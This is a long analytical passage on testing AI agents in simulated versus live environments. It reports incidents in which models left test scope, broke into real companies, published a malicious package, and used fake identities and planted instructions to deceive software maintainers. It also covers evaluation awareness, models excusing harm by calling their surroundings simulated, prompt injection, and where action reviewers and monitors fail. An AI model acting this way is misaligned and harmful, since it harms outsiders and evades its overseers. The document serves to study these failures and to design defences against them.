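Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that a test needs to copy only the aspects of the world that affect the question. If the finance manager wants to know whether her agent matches invoices to purchase orders correctly, it doesn't matter how politely the suppliers write. The copied websites were built on this principle, with only the pages, data and functions that their tasks required, enough surrounding content to prevent shortcuts, and simpler versions of features such as interactive maps.

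Builders can also add particular difficulties back. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated websites with pop-ups, requests to accept cookies, and network delays. *WAREX* (2025) describes a program that sits between the agent and an existing set of test sites and introduces network failures, hostile content and unexpected changes. *WAREX* argues that tests on sites that never fail give a false sense of reliability. These additions are much cheaper than live access, and they let testers measure the effect of one difficulty at a time.

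Simulation results are most reliable for choosing between two agents, because a simulation can be too easy and still rank them correctly. They are less reliable for estimating how often an agent will fail, since the size of the error varies with the agent, the task and the customer. They mostly fail to predict rare and strange events, because builders have to know which features matter before they can include them. Project Vend's overseers left out the law on onion contracts because nobody had thought of it.

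Some of what the finance manager needs to foresee doesn't depend on how realistic the simulation is. If the payment system can't send more than $5,000 a day, that limit caps her losses on payments even if the simulated suppliers were nothing like the real ones, as long as engineers enforce the same limit on the live system. But a result such as "the agent never offered a supplier too much" carries over only if real suppliers don't press the agent harder or more cleverly than the simulated ones did.

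### Paired tests that would settle more

A paired test changes one thing and holds the rest constant. To test simulated customers, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field. If agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators, testers have some reason to trust the rest of the simulated results. The next step would be a test with consenting customers, real orders and a clerk who can undo mistakes. About 160 conversations of each kind would give testers an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. Measuring a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations would take thousands of conversations.

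Testers could copy a set of live websites and run the same agents on the copies and the originals on the same day, with the same harness, time limit and judge. They would then sort the failures on the live sites into outdated tasks, blocked visits and mistakes by the agent, and count only the blocked visits and mistakes against the agent.

A fair test of the simulated shop would have the same model run it and the real shop over the same months, with the same stock, starting money and tools. A human shopkeeper running a third shop would show how much of the loss was due to the agent and how much to office customers trying to get things for free. Andon Labs could also feed real customers' messages into the simulation. If the agent then made the same mistakes as in the real shop, the simulation had lacked realistic customers, and builders could close much of the gap by collecting more such messages.

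To test the effect of configuration, OpenAI could run the same model on the same sealed hacking tasks in both the research harness and the product's harness, each with and without the product's instructions. Publishing all four rates instead of a single ratio would give other people figures they could use. Reporting how many tasks the agent completed would also help, because an agent can avoid attacking anyone by refusing to start the task.

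Dangerous conduct is the hardest to compare, because testers can't let a hacking agent attack real companies to check whether a simulation was accurate. They can work backwards from real incidents, as researchers did with AISI's July tests, but those researchers already had the transcripts. A stricter test would give the simulation's builders only the task and the configuration, and have them use the simulation to predict how often agents overstep before the builders see any records from real use.

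## What agents do when they believe nothing around them is real

A simulation can also mislead testers if the agent recognises it. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. An agent that suspects a test of its honesty or restraint may behave better than it would in real use, which leads testers to trust it too much. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may instead conclude that nobody can get hurt and do things it would otherwise refuse to do, which can harm real people if it is wrong.

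Both errors could occur in the invoice job. Suppose the agent notices that all the suppliers' letters sound as if one AI model wrote them. If a supplier then offers it a bribe, it may refuse because it suspects a test. But it may also threaten a supplier with a baseless lawsuit because it thinks the supplier doesn't exist. Which error occurs depends partly on what sort of test the agent thinks it is in, since restraint may seem right to it in a test of honesty and an attack may seem right in a hacking exercise.

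### How often models suspect a test

Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers now regularly cover whether models recognize tests in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where testers most need to know how the model would behave in real use.

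Anthropic audited the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that interpret a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the tools suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what the model did. Without one, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

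One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. In April, none of the models tested could reliably distinguish the simulation's transcripts from those of real use. By October, AISI's researchers found GPT-6 Astra too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust its results.

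Another remedy is to train models to act the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, calls it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". An agent that did this consistently would avoid both errors. Anthropic's models did not behave this way in the four incidents the company disclosed in the summer of 2026.

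### How Anthropic found the incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, the company had found three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

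After finding the fourth incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. Anthropic reported that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude detecting misconduct by other Claude models, and one of Anthropic's monitors had largely failed to detect it in the Mythos 5 case.

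All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access and didn't say which systems were in scope. The models also ran without the cyber classifiers that protect Anthropic's released products. Each run involved a single agent and took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

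### Irregular's part in the misconfiguration

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that his company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The opening had existed for months, though the correction may have been quick. The agent in the January incident escaped by the same route that a much newer model later used.

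Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had compromised real systems in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but declined to say whether other clients were affected. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Irregular confirmed that the cause was the same.

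Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that these events reveal more about the management of a supplier than about four laboratories losing control of four models. She is right about how the agents got online, but an open connection doesn't explain why models from four developers used it to attack outsiders. The conduct of Anthropic's models suggests that the reasons varied.

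### Four models and four explanations

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It attacked this business in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account. The agent knew that the business and its users were real, but it assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them from the test network.

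Claude Mythos 5 decided to solve its task by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to register the email address, and it took hundreds of actions looking for them. At one point it tried to obtain money for the phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.

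Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that a security check on PyPI's site "smells like the REAL internet", and reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". But it persuaded itself that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for websites' identities and thought the date, 2026, must be made up. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted participants.

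The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, it reached the internet and ran checks to find out whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. The agent assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

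In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and seven more attempts failed. The agent then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, used a password it found there to take administrator control, and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated but, like Opus 4.7, it treated whatever it could reach as part of the exercise.

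Only two of the four models said they were in a simulation. Making a test look more real might have helped with those two, but it would not have corrected the other two models' assumption that they had permission.

### Why Anthropic revised its July account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The company had told its models there was no internet, and it thought this had led them to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target. It warned against concluding much from three cases, but said they made it cautiously optimistic.

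By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but the model may leave out considerations that affected its choice, or justify the choice after making it. To check Mythos 5's written reasoning, investigators showed other instances of Mythos 5 the results of its actions, one at a time and without the earlier context. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly described a result that way only three times, about 1% of the time.

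This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The other instances lacked the context of the exercise and had to answer a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 could ignore the question and did so for 27% of its actions. A sensible person who has been told that everything is simulated will also need more evidence to believe otherwise, but she should eventually change her mind. Suppose she starts out 99% sure of the simulation and then sees three independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each sign cuts her odds in favour of a simulation tenfold, so after the third she should think it about 91% likely that the internet is real. Over nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs, even if many of them were not independent.

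The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is stronger evidence. Investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by the 250th action and to near zero when the agent published the package. In the meantime, the agent had put more work into the plan but had found no good evidence that it was in a simulation.

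The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When investigators described the question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The investigators pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target and asked why it was going ahead. It called its first answer "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. Across all cases in which the model had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission after this kind of challenge 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

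Interpretability tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weaker support. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one tool produced a description implying that the surroundings were real. These descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

Mythos 5 may have believed it wasn't on the real internet partly because it had decided to continue, which would fit the results. In that case, an investigator can't use the stated belief to explain the decision. The results don't prove that the model secretly knew it was on the real internet, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading.

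### What happened when investigators changed the evidence

A more direct method is to change what an agent has seen and check whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this in resampling experiments, which returned to a chosen point in a transcript, edited the evidence there, and had the model continue many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it sincerely believed nothing was real, strong evidence that its surroundings were real should have stopped it.

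Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, investigators added evidence that the internet was real, such as a genuine-looking security certificate. The share of continuations in which the agent said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much the same as without the evidence. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the results included an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations.

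The research model responded more to evidence, but not reliably. When investigators resumed its transcript from the point where it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred (1 − 0.945^10). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the agent might have continued indefinitely. The stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July was therefore at least partly luck.

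Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so the investigators also varied the evidence about whether the model had permission. The table shows how often it then acted against the real business.

| What investigators added | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as by changing data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
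| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

A clear statement about permission made a large difference, while proof that the business was real made almost none. When asked whether it was authorised, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. But when investigators asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always acknowledged that those systems were not covered. It could judge this correctly when asked, but in reruns of key moments it raised the question on its own only 1.5% of the time.

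Investigators also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and found that the reminder became less effective as the model kept working. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one step of its own since then, and in 40% when it had taken three.

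Each continuation in these experiments began with a record full of earlier misconduct, which tends to make the models look worse because they may carry on in the same way. AI models also graded the results and, in the longer continuations, made up the replies from outside systems. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage, because these problems affect all the conditions.

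### Replaying the situation in a simulation

To see how models would behave from the start, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. An auditor model ran the exercise and invented the surroundings, as in Petri. Over 150 runs, Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

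Anthropic presents the newer models as an improvement, which they clearly are compared with Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an exceptionally bad model in this exercise than one stage in a steady improvement. Opus 4.7 did fairly well here, although it had attacked a real business in four runs. Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact ranking because it depends on how the auditor works.

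In every run with severe harm, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said they were in a simulation. They reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to do serious harm when they did.

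A model that calls this exercise a simulation is right, and it may have noticed signs that an AI model wrote the messages from supposed humans. Suppose two agents each do harm in 30% of simulated runs, and only when they think nothing is real. The exercise would score them the same, but they might behave differently on the real internet. One agent has spotted genuine flaws in the simulation that it wouldn't find on the real internet, so it might do no harm there. The other assumes that anything unfamiliar is simulated, so it might do as much harm in reality as in the test.

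The real incidents are evidence that some models do make the second agent's mistake. In their replay of AISI's July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by asking the model directly about the people it was targeting. They report that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. A correct guess that the surroundings are simulated doesn't excuse those attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

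Good behavior in a replay is just as ambiguous. Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI each replayed the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. A low rate of harm may therefore reflect the first error, and a high rate may reflect the second.

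### Whether training in simulations teaches models to assume one

Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments, where a model is correct to think it is in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model might also learn that aggressive actions are acceptable in simulations, because they never hurt anyone in training.

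Some of the company's training records support this. In about one in 4,000 reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying its surroundings were simulated. In one case, it considered that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, then used the card because it was "a sandbox anyway". Most of these episodes came from computer tasks whose intended solution was missing because of a fault. The behavior was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models, which fits its conduct in the incident.

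But the behavior became less common during training. In the group of tasks where Anthropic measured it most closely, Mythos 5's rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, so the training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%, yet it did much less harm than Mythos 5 in the simulated hacking exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated during its incident, although Anthropic presumably trained it in simulations too.

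These figures count misconduct that a model excused by calling its surroundings simulated. They don't measure how readily a model assumes it is in a simulation, and a model could learn that assumption from thousands of harmless episodes. The evidence therefore counts more against the idea that training rewarded the excuse than against the idea that it taught the assumption. A simpler explanation for the incidents is that Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation.

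Anthropic could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one entirely in simulations and the other partly with harmless, read-only access to real websites. If testers then showed both copies the same ambiguous evidence and said nothing about their surroundings, the hypothesis predicts that the first copy would assume a simulation more often. Even if it did, developers would have good reasons to keep training agents mostly in simulations, since live training would expose outsiders to agents that are still learning. They could instead teach agents that thinking a place is simulated doesn't make harmful actions acceptable there. Anthropic's extra alignment training, which seemed to reduce biased reasoning, may help.

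### Wording limits as instructions

People who write prompts for agents can avoid giving them a false premise by phrasing limits as instructions instead of claims. Anthropic has advised outside testers to do this since August 2026, for example by writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If an engineer misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false, and the agent may reason that it has no internet access, so whatever it has reached can't be the internet. The instruction still applies after a misconfiguration, so an agent that finds itself online can tell that it has gone somewhere it shouldn't be.

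In July, Anthropic thought that stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. The resampling experiments partly support this, since the operator's message stopped Opus 4.7 completely and the reminder usually stopped Mythos 5. A simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the prompt said that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count, provides weaker support. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but the simulation differed from the other experiments in many ways.

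None of these experiments directly compares the two wordings. Testers could compare them by running the same exercise with each wording inside a second sandbox, where the agent finds a connection that looks open but leads only to simulated sites.

Instructions can fail too, especially when an agent can't succeed without breaking them. In some of AISI's July tests, the instructions mistakenly barred the agent from a network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. The momentum effect is also a concern, because if a reminder loses much of its force after three steps, a sentence at the top of the prompt may have little influence twenty hours later. A harness could repeat the limits at regular intervals or whenever the agent contacts an unfamiliar system.

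A blocked agent also needs a permitted way to stop. When investigators told the research model it could end a broken task without penalty, in every continuation it did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times and could not, so harness builders also have to check that the command for ending a task works.

In the invoice job, the prompt can limit the agent to writing to the ten listed addresses, forbid threats, and require it to report any dispute it can't settle within those limits. The prompt doesn't need to mention whether the suppliers are real, because these instructions would still be right if an engineer had connected the real mail system by mistake.

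## What gets in and out once an agent has live access

Sometimes engineers connect the real mail system because the finance manager wants her agent to settle real disputes. They may also open a connection so an agent can look up current prices or fetch its own tools. Text and events that nobody at the company chose can then reach the agent, and its messages, files and data can reach people who have never heard of it.

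In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a guide to securing agentic AI (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), the guide tells organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Read literally, that would rule out the invoice job, which involves suppliers' bank details.

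### What comes in

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which someone tries to change what an agent does by planting text in material it reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and other documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. In the invoice job, a fraudster could send a bill with a note telling any AI that reads it to change the supplier's bank details. The agent might follow the note, though a clerk would probably find it suspicious.

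Widely used products have had this weakness. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) lists a prompt injection flaw that researchers at the security company Miggo found in Google's Gemini early that year. A low average failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent obeys a planted instruction only 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

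The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, advises organisations to secure everything that feeds an agent, including user inputs, data sources and messages from other agents (ASD, 2026). Australia's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Engineers therefore have to consider what an agent could do if it obeyed instructions an attacker had planted in its inputs. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads the attacker's text, can see private data and can send information out. Security specialists sometimes call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

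A live connection can also bring in answers that spoil a test. OpenAI initially said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for ExploitGym solutions, though the outside investigators later disputed this explanation (*AI Safety*, 2026). Even without breaking into anything, an agent may find answers through an ordinary search, because people often publish solutions to well-known exercises.

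An agent with live internet access may copy answers during a test of ability, which weakens the argument for allowing that access. Success is therefore less informative than it would be in a sealed network, although failure is more informative. Testers can reduce the problem by using unpublished tasks and checking transcripts to see where each answer came from.

Other things get in by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business partly because the business had nearly the same name as the fictional target. A builder can check one invented name against a list of companies, but can't check every name, address and project that an agent might search for. In the invoice job, a supplier's automatic holiday reply might prompt the agent to write again, and the two systems could exchange messages all night.

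These events are especially risky in hacking tests, where the agent is looking for something to attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that whether a target is simulated or real may make no practical difference to the agent unless testers reliably enforce and observe its scope and outbound traffic.

### What goes out

Private data can leave through any connection that carries information outward, including a search query. In Anthropic's February exercise, for example, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials. The person responsible can foresee the worst leak only if she knows what data the agent can read and where it can send it.

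Taking back a message is harder than protecting most data, because a message affects people as soon as they read it. The same is true of the sensitive form that Claude submitted on a real website. Even a harmless message takes up its recipient's time, and someone who doesn't know that an AI wrote it may trust it or act on it.

A published file can reach people and machines that the agent never contacted. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published had spread to outside systems before the Python registry removed it. So an operator who plans to delete whatever an agent publishes by mistake may be too late, even if she reacts quickly.

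Agents also leave traces that later runs can find. Claude Mythos Preview posted details of its escape on obscure public websites, where another agent with a search tool could come across them. Resetting the sandbox doesn't remove those posts, so a later run may start under different conditions even if its container is identical.

An agent can even do some of its work outside its sandbox. AISI reported in July 2026 that a misconfiguration had made one of its hacking tests impossible to solve. The model persistently tried to cheat, and it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage. Builders who list what an agent can do inside its container also have to consider the computers it can use elsewhere.

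### AISI's incident of July 2026

Nearly all of these channels played a part in an incident at AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. It follows that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of scope, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models.

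These runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably one of these agents. If so, the two actions by OpenAI's model might not have happened without what Anthropic's model left behind.

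Most of the actions came from one long effort by Mythos 5. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that covers about 34 hours. The agent searched GitHub for terms related to its fictional task and found an open-source project that it mistakenly thought was part of the exercise. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install. Its proposed change looked like a crash fix.

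To get the code approved, the agent researched the project's two maintainers and emailed them under invented names. It used a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer who supported the change. It also planted a prompt injection of its own, in the form of hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used the fake reviewer account to back up the denial. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting another identity.

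According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI's report called this the clearest example the institute had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions to do so. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's overreach and dishonesty severe. Anthropic had found no attempts to conceal evidence in the four incidents from its own tests. One plausible reason for the difference is that a real person in AISI's test was publicly objecting to what the agent had done.

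Mythos 5 held back from more extensive hacking at some points, according to Risky Bulletin's summary of the technical report.

No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI found that agents explored their surroundings, as they often do, but none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, as intended. Outsiders had no comparable protection, because AISI had deliberately opened the connection to them.

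#### How AISI noticed and what limited the harm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. This was odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had proposed on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident and stopped the related tests. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

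AISI responded quickly after the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no real-time monitor designed for this test. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had used only ordinary web traffic, AISI might have taken considerably longer to notice.

People outside AISI prevented the worst outcomes. A maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused to approve it. The member of the public who suspected the code opened it in his own sandbox, which helped protect him, although the agent briefly gained access to the sandbox. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

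#### Why it happened

AISI names four contributing causes. The agent kept looking for ways to complete a difficult task, and some that it found involved deceiving people. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. The agents had open internet access, with no monitor designed for the test. Nobody had told them to stay away from outsiders or avoid manipulating people.

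The faulty prompts can't fully explain this, because agents also went out of scope in some runs that included the necessary instructions. The missing instructions may have mattered more. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. When they added an average of about four pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence.

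When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples (12%). As with Opus 4.7, an explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence that the target was real. But 12% is a high failure rate for a rule that protects strangers, and with so few samples the true rate could be between about 3% and 31%. The researchers note that operators would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might have a different effect.

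The model also read ordinary details as signs of a simulation. Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers who use a coding assistant now keep such a file with their code, so it was no evidence either way. Builders can't remove every real-world detail that a model might misread this way.

#### The rule that access needs a reason

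AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, add monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and review how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access, and AISI is adding checks that each task is solvable by its intended route. By 1 October it had made the three promised changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and it resumed most of its testing. Later that month, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

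Requiring a reason would not have been enough by itself in July, because AISI had a good one. Its agents needed to download tools. The rule is useful if the reviewer also asks how much access the reason justifies. Downloading a tool requires an agent to retrieve files from a site, but not to open accounts, send email or propose changes to other people's software.

### Opening access by degrees

Organisations can therefore open one kind of access at a time. ASD advises them to give agents more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly began by restoring a more limited way to run code, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI later said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training. Campbell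 (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, attributes the decision to a series of incidents.

The most restricted form of access gives an agent only cached copies of web pages. Engineers can then know in advance which pages are available and search them for known answers, and the agent's reading can't affect outsiders. This setup loses both advantages if the cache also fetches live pages. Even without live pages, nobody can foresee how an agent will respond to everything in a large collection, which may include planted instructions.

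An allowlist controls which sites an agent can connect to, but not what it will find there or whom it will meet. In AISI's case, a list without email and file-transfer services would have blocked some of the agent's direct approaches to the maintainers. But the malicious code went through GitHub, which is on many allowlists for coding agents. A proxy like METR's lets agents copy projects from GitHub but not upload them. It would have addressed the main attack and still let the agent download tools, but it would not have kept out hostile text.

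A **credential broker** is a program outside the sandbox that keeps passwords and keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. The cloud version of Claude Code handles GitHub credentials this way. The operator can foresee which of her accounts the agent can use and what it can do with each. The agent never sees the keys, so it can't leave one in a public message for later runs to find. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one leaks.

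A broker can't check whether a permitted request is wise. If the invoice agent follows a planted note and asks to pay the wrong supplier, the broker will make the payment as long as it is within the limits. A broker also controls only the accounts the operator provides. AISI's agent created its own accounts on GitHub, so a broker would have made little difference unless network rules had also stopped the agent from signing up.

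### What happened when Anthropic tested its action reviewer on real incidents

Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which checks each action before it takes effect, is a more flexible control. Anthropic ran it on the records of the first three incidents the company had disclosed, to see what the reviewer would have blocked. Anthropic also resumed the runs a limited number of times from the points where the reviewer intervened.

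| Model in the incident | Actions the reviewer would have blocked | What the model tended to do after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Try similar actions, which the reviewer often blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stop attacking the real target but continue to gather information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely try to continue the attack |

Anthropic concludes that the reviewer would have caught the first two incidents but mostly failed to catch the third. It says this is probably because the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the reviewer is instructed not to block the intended activities of those exercises. The research model was doing much the same things a hacking test calls for, but to someone else's machines. A reviewer can't reliably detect this unless it has been told which machines are in scope,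 and Anthropic's prompts had not specified them.

The three results vary too much for one figure to describe how well the reviewer works. Their average is 43%, far from the result in the third case. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the same kind of reviewer missed only about 17% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task. The two measures differ because the incident figures count all of a model's actions, including harmless ones that a reviewer should allow. Still, someone who knew only the 17% figure would not have expected the reviewer to fail in one of three real incidents.

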